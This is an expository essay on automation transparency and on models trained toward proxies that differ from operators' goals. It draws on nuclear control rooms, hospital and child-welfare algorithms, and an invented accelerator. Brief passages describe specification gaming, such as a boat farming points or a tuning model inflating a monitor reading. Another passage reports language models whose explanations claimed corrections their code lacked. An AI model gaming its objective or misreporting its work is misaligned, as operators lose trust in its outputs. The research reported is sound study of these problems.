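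In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out the procedures for a cold start-up of the plant. The crew monitored it and intervened when it was interrupted. Some crews had extra displays that showed the step in progress, any alerts, the actions to come and the agent's history. These displays made no difference to the operators' workload, situation awareness, goal achievement or ratings of their own performance, but operators who had them detected fewer process deviations and checked system information less often.

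*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) cites the result as evidence that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. Distraction fits the data better than overload, because the operators didn't report a higher workload. They may also have watched the agent's displays instead of the plant, or trusted the agent more because they could follow its steps. The experiments differed in the type of automation, the task and the displays, so they can't show which of these made transparency stop working.

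The nuclear results favour putting a change tag beside the magnet current it explains in the invented control room. They give less support to a separate page listing all the tuning model's past and planned actions, although that page would be easier to build.

### Displays for automated advice

Most research on transparency has used simpler tasks than running a power plant. Twelve of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used participants who weren't experts, typically students or local residents, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Overall, the results tended to favour transparency, with many exceptions. Only nine experiments measured situation awareness, and several of those found no effect.

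Only two experiments in the review found that adding information to a screen increased workload, while others found no change or a decrease. In one of the two, people's eyes rested longer on the display. In the other, the increase came mainly from ratings of physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the extra text people had to read.

The results are more encouraging where people accept or reject a system's advice, as the operator does in advise mode. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that earlier studies usually found that transparency helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice. However, some experiments found no benefit, and in one, people became less accurate because they tended to agree with the automation.

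Transparency doesn't make up for a lack of time. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* reports an experiment in which people had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They made better decisions when the advice was more transparent and worse ones when they had less time, but transparency didn't reduce the effect of time pressure. So if the invented laboratory gives operators a minute to veto a change, a better display doesn't justify cutting that to 20 seconds. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues also found, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, that people who chose their own level of transparency were no more accurate than people with a fixed level.

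These experiments don't yet show exactly what a designer should display. Eight of the 17 in the review used the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which sorts information into three levels. The first covers the automation's current actions and goals, the second its reasoning, and the third its predictions and how uncertain they are. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe found that researchers had assigned the same information to different levels in different experiments, and sometimes to several levels in one display, so "level 2" may not mean the same thing across experiments. They judged the evidence insufficient to validate the model.

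Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tried showing people the situation before the AI's recommendation. They ran two online experiments with 90 people each, in which each person judged ten proposed landings on Mars. For each landing, participants saw six charts and decided whether to go ahead. They then saw a scripted verdict presented as an AI's and could change their decision. Before the charts, some participants viewed three screens about satellite positions, weather and the angle of entry, and some also answered questions about them. A control group went straight to the charts.

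In the first experiment, the AI was always right. Before participants saw its verdict, their own judgments matched it in about 60% to 85% of cases without the screens and 80% to 95% with them (p = 0.0001). After they saw the verdict, average agreement was about 90% with or without the screens. The extra information therefore improved participants' initial judgments but had no significant effect on their final decisions.

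In the second experiment, the AI was right only 60% of the time. When it was wrong, people who had seen the screens followed it less often (p = 0.0006), although even the best-informed group followed it about 40% of the time. Across all landings, the screens had no statistically significant effect on final agreement (p = 0.08). Participants with the screens reported more effort and mental demand, and their trust in the AI's abilities did not differ significantly from the control group's.

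The experiment's design favoured the screens. The AI failed in particular weather conditions, and one of the screens showed the weather, so the control group had no way to learn when to distrust the AI. The experiment supports adding a similar display to the invented control room, one that marks restarts, if the developers already know that the tuning model is unreliable after a restart. It provides less guidance if nobody knows when the model is unreliable.

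### Showing actions and explaining a neural network

Srivastava's participants never received an explanation of how the AI reached its verdict. An operator can learn a lot about an automated system without such explanations, which people often call "transparency". The invented panel can show that the tuning model is in act mode, that it moved a magnet by 0.2 A at 03:40, which readings it received and how close it is to its limits. This information comes from logs and settings and is accurate even if nobody understands the neural network inside the model.

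Explaining why the network chose 0.2 A is a separate research problem. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe describe two approaches. Developers can build a model simple enough to interpret, or build an opaque one and explain its outputs afterwards, for example by estimating which inputs influenced them most. They note that both approaches originally served developers. A developer can spend a week studying one output, but an operator may have only a minute.

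Srivastava and colleagues doubt that two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, suit urgent decisions. Small changes in the inputs can produce very different explanations, and the computing time for SHAP grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For a tuning model with 30 input readings, an exact SHAP calculation would involve about a billion combinations. Approximations are faster but add another source of error. An operator also can't easily check an explanation against the network itself.

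Some explanation may still be possible when a system is opaque. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe suggest giving operators a simplified rationale that is good enough to justify relying on a decision or rejecting it. They call this level of understanding, between full and none, "attainable comprehension", but they had found no established method of designing for it. The nuclear crews who heard why equipment had failed don't provide evidence that it works for opaque systems, because their automation followed rules that engineers had written.

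### When operators are better off not seeing

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe also defend automation that operators don't see. Their example is electronic stability control, which silently compensates when a car loses traction during braking or steering. They see little technical reason to show the driver its inner workings. They argue that in a plant with thousands of automatic functions, displaying all of them would almost certainly overload the operators.

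They apply the same argument to the 737 MAX, whose accidents they see as a warning about hidden automation but not a refutation of it. They speculate that MCAS might have run safely in the background if it had required consistent readings from several sensors, if sensor maintenance had been more reliable, and if the cockpit had not overloaded the pilots and obscured the problem.

There is a strong argument for keeping some functions off the main screen. Every magnet supply in the invented laboratory has an internal regulator that corrects its current many times a second, and no operator wants to be told about each correction. The operator never has to do the regulator's job, and she changes the current it holds steady only by giving it a new setting. The beam-centring script should stay visible because she also moves the same beam by hand. A hidden function also needs to fail in a way that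 operators can recognise, which is why cars with stability control have a warning lamp for faults in it.

The overload argument doesn't justify leaving a function out of the manual or the register. An entry there takes up no space on the screen, and somebody will need it when the function behaves unexpectedly. In Boeing's case, the argument could at most excuse the missing display.

### What the law requires

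Boeing also had a regulatory reason to describe MCAS as little as possible. Minutes from a company meeting, quoted by Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, record a concern that emphasising MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact".

In December 2020, Congress responded to the accidents with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers of large airliners to disclose to the FAA how certain systems work and how they can fail. This applies to any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a safety-critical function needed to control the aircraft or changes its flight path or airspeed. MCAS fits this definition. The flight manuals must also describe any such system and tell the crew what to do if it fails or behaves abnormally.

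The European Union's AI Act has broader rules for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 13, the provider must make the system transparent enough for the organisation that uses it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people who supervise it can understand its abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Neither article requires a complete account of a neural network's internal reasoning.

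Under an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, these articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some in critical infrastructure, recruitment and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the EU legislation listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), legislators postponed the rules because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready, but the new dates will hold even if the standards aren't finished.

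By contrast, the Act's transparency duties that have applied since 2 August 2026 require organisations to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to label AI-generated content. An operator who already knows that the tuning model is an AI system would not learn from these disclosures which mode it is in.

Many existing systems may escape Articles 13 and 14 even after the new dates. Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities follow a separate rule. An organisation could therefore keep using an old system with a poor display. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) adds that the amendment removed AI in products under the EU's Machinery Regulation from the direct scope of the high-risk rules.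 Under the amendment, organisations that use high-risk systems must still assign oversight to people with suitable competence and training.

The hypothetical tuning model would probably not count as high-risk, because Annex III covers particular uses in critical infrastructure and tuning a research accelerator is unlikely to be one of them. The beam-centring script wouldn't count as AI, because it follows one fixed rule that a physicist wrote.

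## When the model is trained for something other than the operator's goal

Suppose the hypothetical laboratory has listed its tuning model in the register, tagged every magnet change and shown the correct mode on the panel. The register lists the model's purpose as "improves the beam". The operator takes this to mean high intensity and few lost protons, but the developers trained the model for intensity alone.

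### How a proxy replaces the goal

To train a model, developers need a quantity they can calculate for thousands of cases, but they often can't calculate the outcome people care about. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the examples of a school that wants to improve "academic success" and a hospital that wants to assess "quality of care". No record contains either quantity, so the organisations use data they already have, such as graduation or hospital readmission, as proxies. The paper calls an imperfect fit between a proxy and the real goal a "proxy-construct mismatch".

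The developers then train and test the model on the proxy. It does well, so the laboratory puts it into service. The designer of the control room panel may relabel "predicted intensity" as "beam quality" so that operators will understand it. The operator sees the output but not the training target, and she reads the output as advice about her own goal.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes three specifications to show where a system can depart from its intended goal. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug without breaking anything. The design specification is the formula the designer writes down, perhaps with penalties for moving slowly or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the system does in use. Target mismatch is a gap between the ideal and the design specification. In a control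 room this gap can be wider than the designer realises, because the operator may want something that nobody told the designer about.

### A better score and a worse beam

Suppose the operator values a setting at its intensity minus twice its beam loss, with both in the same arbitrary units. Losses count double because stray protons damage the equipment. The model can choose setting A or setting B. Setting B puts more protons into each pulse but lets more of them stray.

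| Setting | Intensity | Loss | Model's score | Operator's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 100 | 100 − 2 × 2 = 96 |
| B | 104 | 6 | 104 | 104 − 2 × 6 = 92 |

The model picks B, which improves its own score by 4 and makes the beam worth 4 less to the operator. If the panel graphs intensity, she sees the intensity rise and concludes the model is working as it should.

A change of setting alters the operator's value by ΔI − 2ΔL, where ΔI is the change in intensity and ΔL the change in loss. The model therefore leaves her worse off whenever it raises intensity and increases loss by more than half the rise in intensity. Whether B is a mistake depends on how she weighs loss against intensity. If she counted a unit of loss as less than a unit of intensity, B would be the better setting for her too.

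The model's earlier successes make the problem harder to suspect. If the shift began with an intensity of 80 and a loss of 10, worth 60 to the operator, the move to setting A raised the beam's value to her by 36, and only the latest step lowered it.

A weaker model that got stuck at A would have been more useful to her. Improving the search for higher intensity takes the beam further from what she wants, even though developers would normally count it as progress.

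### Costs, targets, time and inputs

In the example above, the model is trained for something the operator does want, but its objective leaves out a downside. Rudner and Toner describe a similar problem on social media platforms, where recommendation systems maximise engagement, measured by clicks or time on the site. Some users find disinformation or extremist content very engaging, so a system that doesn't account for the harm will show them more of it.

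Sometimes a model is trained toward the wrong target. Amazon developed a tool that rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. Its developers had trained it on the résumés of people the company had already hired, so it favoured applicants who resembled them. After several months, the engineers discovered that it gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Rudner and Toner say it is unclear how far Amazon used the tool in practice.

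A model can also have the right target over the wrong period. If the operator wants beam for the whole week but developers score the tuning model on the next ten minutes, the model may choose a setting that slowly overheats a magnet coil. Every ten-minute score will be good until the coil fails partway through the week.

Finally, the model may lack an input. Suppose the developers do train it on intensity minus twice the loss, but nobody connects the loss monitor nearest the experiment. The model now has the operator's objective but is missing information. The operator still makes much the same mistake as with a mismatched objective, because she assumes that the model's choice accounts for every loss she can see on her screen.

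These faults need different repairs. For example, adding a loss term to the objective won't help a model that can't read the loss monitor.

### When a prediction is about the wrong event

Many models only make predictions, which a person then acts on. Suppose the laboratory wants warning of faulty power supplies. Technicians can't confirm a fault without opening the supply, so the developers train a model to predict trips, the automatic shutdowns that the control system logs. The model gives one supply a 10% chance of tripping, and the operator mistakes this for a 10% chance that the supply is faulty.

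The two chances are related as follows:

P(fault) = P(trip) × P(fault | trip) + P(no trip) × P(fault | no trip)

Suppose 80% of the supplies that trip are faulty, and so are 10% of those that don't. A supply with a 10% score then has a 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 17%, chance of being faulty. Suppose the laboratory also has older supplies with less sensitive trips, and 30% of those that don't trip are faulty. An older supply with the same 10% score has a 35% chance of being faulty.

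The model could be perfectly calibrated on trips, meaning that among both old and new supplies, one in ten of those it scores at 10% trips. An operator who sends technicians to the supplies with the highest scores would still neglect the older ones.

### Health cost and health need

Hospitals in the United States made this kind of substitution when selecting patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra appointments and attention from dedicated nurses. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. Such software scores about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates.

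In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. Its stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict medical costs. The researchers compared its scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

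At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The software didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. However, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, discrimination, and lower trust in the health system. Because of this gap, a model that predicts costs accurately has to underrate the needs of Black patients.

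To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label, which is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. They tested the models on a third of the data, which they had kept out of training. This table describes the 3% that each model scored highest:

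| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital that compared these models by how accurately they predicted costs would choose the one that selected the fewest Black patients. That comparison was normal in the industry. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used products, including this one, in the same way.

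Even so, cost seemed a reasonable choice, because the programmes aimed partly to save money, insurers record costs carefully, and health has no single measure. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for health. A doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the record, so people with poor access to care may be sicker than their records show.

Doctors knew their patients and could have corrected the scores, but they did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%. The researchers didn't ask doctors what they thought the score meant, and enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so the study is strong evidence of a target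 mismatch and its effects, but not of what the doctors believed.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. With the original label, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients at the same risk scores. The new label cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

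### Immediate safety and later placement

Child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, knew that their tool predicted something other than what they had to decide. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener gathers information and recommends whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, screeners have also used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives a risk score from 1 to 20. A supervisor makes the final decision and must use an override process to turn down a case that scores 18 or more.

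For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and two supervisors make 14 decisions.

The workers wanted to know whether a child was safe in the near term, but the tool estimated the risk of certain adverse outcomes over two years. A high score meant a high risk of future placement outside the home. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes placement as a proxy for the main question in the decision, whether the child is at risk. One supervisor said that a 15- or 16-year-old reported only for missing school could get a high score because of records from other public programmes, even though truancy didn't put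 the teenager at high risk.

Workers mostly relied on the caller's allegations and their own knowledge of the family. In one case, the score seemed high because the records included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so the workers overrode it. In another, they sent a low-scoring case for investigation because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative who wasn't in the tool's data. They also discounted high scores that seemed to come from separated parents repeatedly reporting each other.

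Workers had to figure out much of the tool's behaviour themselves because the county deliberately told them little about the model, fearing that they would manipulate its inputs to get the score they wanted. Screeners made a game of guessing scores, and some workers ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Their guesses were often right, but the tool still surprised them.

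Workers who knew about the mismatch couldn't always act on it. Staff discussed overrides at monthly meetings, and several workers felt pressure not to disagree with the tool too often. Some said they sometimes followed a score against their own judgement. *Leveraging Expert Consistency* warns that tools with narrow targets can also change the criteria people use to make decisions. If that happened here, workers would disagree with the tool less because they had adopted its target, and managers might mistake the change for better use of the tool.

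Screeners focused on the immediate allegation partly because some of them found the tool unreliable. A deputy director of the county's human services department had described this focus as a matter of trust in the score, but a screener could believe every prediction and still think the tool predicted the wrong outcome. That screener would disagree with the county about the purpose of screening, which a more accurate score won't settle. The county could reasonably reply that harm a year from now matters too, and some workers agreed, though they were unsure how to combine a two-year risk with an immediate one.

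Another weakness of the placement record is that the county's own decisions affect it. Suppose an investigation leads to help for a family and the child stays at home. The data show no placement, so the model learns that similar families are low risk. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) explains that a model trained on such outcomes without adjusting for the effect of investigation will screen out families who would probably benefit from services.

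Kawakami and colleagues studied 13 workers at one agency and did not measure whether the workers' decisions were better for children. They cite some supporting evidence from an earlier statistical analysis, in which workers reliably overrode erroneous scores. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) also reports that workers reduced the tool's racial disparities. Neither finding shows how the workers would have decided without the tool.

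### Instructions that narrow the task

The person who writes a language model's instructions can narrow its objective after training. In a single-author preprint, *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested whether models omit dangerous findings when the request is about something else. Shin created 64 written radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and an unrelated finding that needed urgent attention, such as air trapped under pressure around a lung.

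The four models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time when told to report all clinically significant findings. When told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The two GPT models completed the work-up but left out the dangerous finding in 69% to 75% of scenarios. Since the models were able to report the finding under the broader instruction, a lack of ability can't explain the omissions.

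Shin also varied the number of questions about the nodule in 24 of the scenarios. With no such question, the models reported the danger every time, and with one they almost never did. Adding one question also cut the average answer from 1,770 characters to 189. With three questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported the danger 88% of the time, while the GPT models still never did.

Three larger models, tested on the same 24 scenarios, differed sharply. GPT-5 never mentioned the danger under the narrow instructions, though only nine of its comparisons for the nodule work-up were usable because it often returned empty responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in at least 83%, and in 96% even when the instruction forbade any other finding or safety warning. A model can therefore still mention the danger when the request is narrow, and Shin found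 no consistent relationship between omission and model size.

In another of Shin's tests, the instruction was to report only the nodule and mention nothing else, and the first four models all omitted the danger every time. It is fair to say that they were following instructions there. That explanation is less convincing for the ordinary work-up, because a doctor who asks for one hardly means to exclude a life-threatening emergency. She may also never see the instruction, if a developer wrote it into the software, and would then take a report of no problems with the nodule to mean that the patient was well.

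The scenarios were artificial, and other language models judged the answers, which the author only spot-checked. Shin also tried real chest X-rays and saw similar omissions, but the judges disagreed too often to give a reliable measurement. The study shows that the effect exists in these models but doesn't measure how often it would occur in a hospital.

### Questions that depend on missing plant state

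Language models that handle commands to machines can lack the information they need to answer safely. An operator might type "set machine speed to 100 RPM" into a chat interface. The change is safe if the light curtain, a protective sensor that uses light beams, is clear, and unsafe if something is blocking it. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) point out in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, also a preprint, that a model which receives only the text can't tell these situations apart.

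Their proof compares two situations with the same command, one where the right answer is "allow" and one where it is "deny". If the model answers "allow" with probability q, it is right in the first with probability q and in the second with probability 1 − q. The expected number of correct answers is q + (1 − q) = 1 out of 2 whatever q is, so better reasoning can't raise it.

The researchers tested four open-weights models on 15 such pairs of cases from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. A model scored a point only if it answered both cases in a pair correctly. Without the machine's state, none of the models could reliably distinguish the cases, even with the safety rules. With both the rules and the state, Mistral Small 24B got 13 pairs right, Qwen 2.5 14B 11, Mistral 7B 4 and Llama 3.1 8B none. The missing state was therefore the only problem on some pairs, but weak models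 also contributed to the failures on others.

The researchers wrote the commands and most of the rules, supplied clean and current readings, and ran nothing on real or simulated equipment. The scores come from four fairly small models on a small test. The proof doesn't depend on these conditions and applies to a model of any size.

An operator could easily overlook the missing input because she can see the light curtain's status on her own panel and may assume the assistant can too. Taukoor and colleagues cite a case in which other researchers connected a language model to a spray-coating machine with no safety check between the model and the controller. A model connected this way needs the machine's state, or something downstream has to check its commands against that state.

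### Errors, exploits and accuracy scores

Setting B produced the beam intensity of 104 that the tuning model predicted. If the beam had reached only 97, the model would have been inaccurate, and the developers could have found the error in testing and perhaps reduced it with better data. In Rudner and Toner's terms, an inaccurate model's revealed specification falls short of its design specification, whereas a mismatched model can meet its design specification exactly and still miss the ideal one.

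Target mismatch also differs from specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flaw in its objective to score well in a way nobody intended. In one racing game, a boat learned to earn points by circling a harbour and repeatedly setting itself on fire instead of finishing the race. The tuning model would do something similar if it steered stray protons into the intensity monitor, so that the monitor read 104 when the pulse contained only 95 units. An operator could catch this by comparing the reading with that of a second monitor. At setting B, the monitors agree because the extra protons are real.

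The boundary between the two problems isn't sharp, since both begin with an objective that leaves something out, but the exploits tend to be easy to notice. Rudner and Toner say that the simplest specification problems usually become obvious well before deployment, while subtler ones may appear only over a long time or at a large scale. The hospital software predicted costs, as its developers intended, so a tester would have noticed nothing strange.

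Accuracy scores miss the mismatch because testers usually measure them against the proxy. Let f be the model's prediction, Z the proxy and Y what the operator values. The difference between what she values and what the model predicts is

Y − f = (Y − Z) + (Z − f)

A test on recorded data measures only Z − f, because the records contain Z but rarely Y. At setting B, the prediction and the measured intensity are both 104, so the test shows no error, but the operator's value is 92, which makes Y − Z equal to −12. At setting A, Y − Z is −4. If Y − Z had been the same at both settings, the model would have ranked them correctly and intensity would have been a good enough proxy. More test data of the same kind would make the estimate of Z − f more precise but give no information about Y − Z.

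Testing each group separately may not help either. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the hospital software passed such a test on costs for both Black and White patients. They discovered the bias only by comparing the scores with other measures of health.

An accuracy score can also mislead when a model is missing an input. Taukoor and colleagues tested their models on 50 cases, 33 unsafe and 17 safe. Given only the text, Mistral Small 24B denied every command and scored 66%, while Mistral 7B allowed every command and scored 34%. Neither model distinguished safe cases from unsafe ones, so the 32-percentage-point gap reflects only the mix of cases.

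Researchers who study how people work with AI can make the same mistake. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) reports that experiments in this field have largely overlooked the difference between the recorded label and the outcome that experts care about. An experimenter who scores people against the label can count a justified override as an error. Suppose a screener decides not to investigate a truant teenager with a score of 19, and the county places him in foster care 18 months later. Her decision would count as a mistake even if the teenager was safe when she made it.

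## Setting, stating and checking the model's objective

The developers could have kept the tuning model away from setting B by asking an operator whether she would accept four more units of loss for four more units of intensity. She gives a unit of loss twice the weight of a unit of intensity, so she would have refused. They didn't ask because everyone thought they knew what a better beam was.

### Asking operators before building the model

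Operators handle many side effects by habit and leave them out when someone asks about their goals. An operator who has always avoided settings that warm a certain coil may describe a good beam without mentioning the coil. Miceli and colleagues write that machine experts at Fermilab will have to formalise their operating practices before higher levels of automation are possible. Developers will probably learn more from concrete cases than from general questions. For instance, they could show operators old high-intensity settings and ask which ones they would refuse to run.

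We can also get numbers from such choices. Suppose the invented laboratory has four settings, and each operator values a setting at its intensity minus w times its loss. For the operator who counts losses double, w is 2.

| Setting | Intensity | Loss | Value at w = 0.5 | Value at w = 2 | Value at w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 99 | 96 | 92 |
| B | 104 | 6 | 101 | 92 | 80 |
| C | 97 | 1 | 96.5 | 95 | 93 |
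| D | 101 | 4 | 99 | 93 | 85 |

If an operator prefers A to B, her w is above 1, because she gives up 4 units of intensity to avoid 4 units of loss. If she also prefers A to C, her w is below 3, because she won't give up another 3 units of intensity to avoid 1 unit of loss.

Developers at Google had partly built an AI assistant that grades prostate cancer before they learned that pathologists minded missed tumours far more than false alarms. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) report in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* that the team discovered this unwritten preference while preparing onboarding materials. Pathologists could review anything the assistant marked, but nothing would draw their attention to a tumour it missed. The team then tuned the model to miss fewer tumours, but because it was already partly built, they also had to relabel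 data and repeat evaluations. Cai, Winter and colleagues suggest drafting onboarding materials early in the design.

The pathologists' answer depended on what they would check themselves. *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, an economics working paper, makes the general point that an AI's value depends on how its predictions combine with human verification and other sources of information. Developers therefore need to ask about operators' routines as well as their goals.

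### Comparing proxies with the real outcome

Once developers know roughly what operators value, they can test a proxy before training a model on it. They count the pairs of settings that the proxy ranks in the same order as the operator. When w is 2, the operator ranks the four settings A, C, D, B. Ranking by intensity matches her order on only one of the six pairs, A over C, while ranking by low loss matches it on five.

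A model trained only to minimise loss would switch the beam off, even though low loss looks like the better proxy. The test did not reveal this problem because all four settings had a useful beam. Developers should include extreme settings in the test, since an optimiser will search for them. A real laboratory would also have to use slower methods to measure what operators value, such as counting protons at the experiment and surveying the beam pipe for radioactivity. It could do this for a few dozen settings but not for the whole training set.

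Some mismatches can be seen without any measurement. *AI Mismatches* (2025) presents a method for finding potential harms before development and applies it to the Allegheny screening tool. It concludes that the county could have identified the gap between what the tool predicts, foster placement within two years, and what the workers needed before building it. This is easier to say nine years after the tool went into use, but the comparison requires only descriptions of the prediction and the decision.

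Recorded outcomes need a further check if people's earlier decisions affected them. Suppose 100 families have identical records. Screeners sent 60 of them for investigation and screened out the other 40. Later, 6 of the 60 and 12 of the 40 were reported again. A model trained on all 100 predicts a risk of 18%, but a screener considering screening out a family with the same record needs to know the risk without an investigation, which is 30%. Developers can get this figure by training only on the screened-out families. This correction assumes that the two groups don't differ in ways the records leave out, which is doubtful here because screeners also hear the caller's allegations.

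Developers who ask a language model to write the code can't count on it to make this correction. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic prediction tasks in child welfare, healthcare and employment. Without guidance, the six models tested in August 2026 never corrected for past decisions in the child welfare and healthcare tasks. Five newer models did so in 23% of child welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. In the employment tasks, the older models made the correction in 20% of responses and the newer ones in 78%. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the method, 99% to 100% of responses used a suitable procedure.

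The explanations that came with the code were unreliable. In 57% of the newer models' unguided child welfare responses, the text acknowledged the problem but the code didn't fix it. Zhang and Coston also cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been instructed at random to favour. A team that doesn't specify the target may therefore end up with an arbitrary one.

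### Weights, limits and trade-offs

With a weighted objective, developers put the operators' w into the formula that the model maximises. The model then picks B if w is below 1, A if it is between 1 and 3, and C if it is above 3. If the operators' answers suggest that w is near 2, the developers don't need an exact figure. If the answers cluster around 1, a small error can change the choice between A and B, so the developers should ask more questions.

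With a hard limit, the model maximises intensity among the settings whose loss is no higher than, say, 3. This rules out B and D, and the model picks A because it has higher intensity than C. A hard limit suits losses that operators won't accept for any gain in intensity, such as those high enough to damage a magnet. Operators can also easily check whether the model has stayed within the limit.

However, the limit does not penalize losses below 3. The model would rank a setting with an intensity of 100.1 and a loss of 3 above setting A, although the operator would value the first at 94.1 and A at 96. Developers can avoid this by combining the limit with a weight on the remaining loss. They also need a margin for measurement error. If the loss monitor may read 0.5 too low, the limit on its reading should be 2.5. Finally, they must decide what the model does when no setting meets the limit,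 as might happen after a restart.

The model can also leave the trade-off to the operator by showing her every setting that no other setting beats on both intensity and loss. It would show all four settings in the table but would leave out a setting with an intensity of 99 and a loss of 5, because A is better on both.

A weighted objective can miss a setting that an operator would want, such as D. No value of w makes D the best choice, because A beats it whenever w is above 0.5 and B beats it whenever w is below 1.5. But an operator who needs an intensity of at least 101 tonight, and can't accept a loss above 5, would want D. She would find it on the list, or by setting the loss limit to 5. Choosing from a list takes time, so it suits a decision she makes once a shift, not one the model makes every few minutes.

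### Telling operators what the model is for

Experts want to know a model's objective before they start using it. For *Hello AI* (2019), Cai, Winter and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists in a laboratory before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. As well as the reasons for individual predictions, the pathologists wanted to know the model's strengths and limitations, its medical point of view, and its design objective (what its developers had optimised it for). They compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion. A pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to grade severely can allow for it.

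The interviews show what these pathologists wanted to know, but not whether getting that information would improve diagnosis. *Sibyl* (2021) shows the confusion that can follow without it. Social workers reviewed old child welfare cases using the same kind of risk score as Allegheny's, and some were unsure what the score meant and therefore how to use it. The researchers nevertheless ruled out an unhelpful prediction target as a problem, because the developers had built the model to provide relevant information. This argument is weak because the developers' intention doesn't establish that the target suits the workers' decision.

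Operators probably won't work out a model's objective from examples of its responses. In a user study for *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), people saw sample responses from a language model and chose its objective from four options. They were right 39.9% of the time when an algorithm had picked the samples to represent the objective, and 25.5% of the time when the samples were random, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

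The developers should therefore write the objective down in plain words. For the invented tuning model, the statement might read:

> The model looks for the setting that gives the highest beam intensity over the next ten minutes with a total measured loss of no more than 3. It reads the intensity monitor halfway down the line and eight loss monitors. It does not read the coil temperatures or the loss monitor nearest the experiment, so it is worth checking both before leaving a setting in place for several hours.

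The hardest part to write is the description of what the model doesn't use, because developers tend to think about the inputs it has. When Cai and colleagues asked engineers to describe a model's inputs, one replied "images and metadata". The researchers got more useful answers by asking which inputs a doctor would normally consider but the model lacks, and which inputs the model uses but the doctor can't see.

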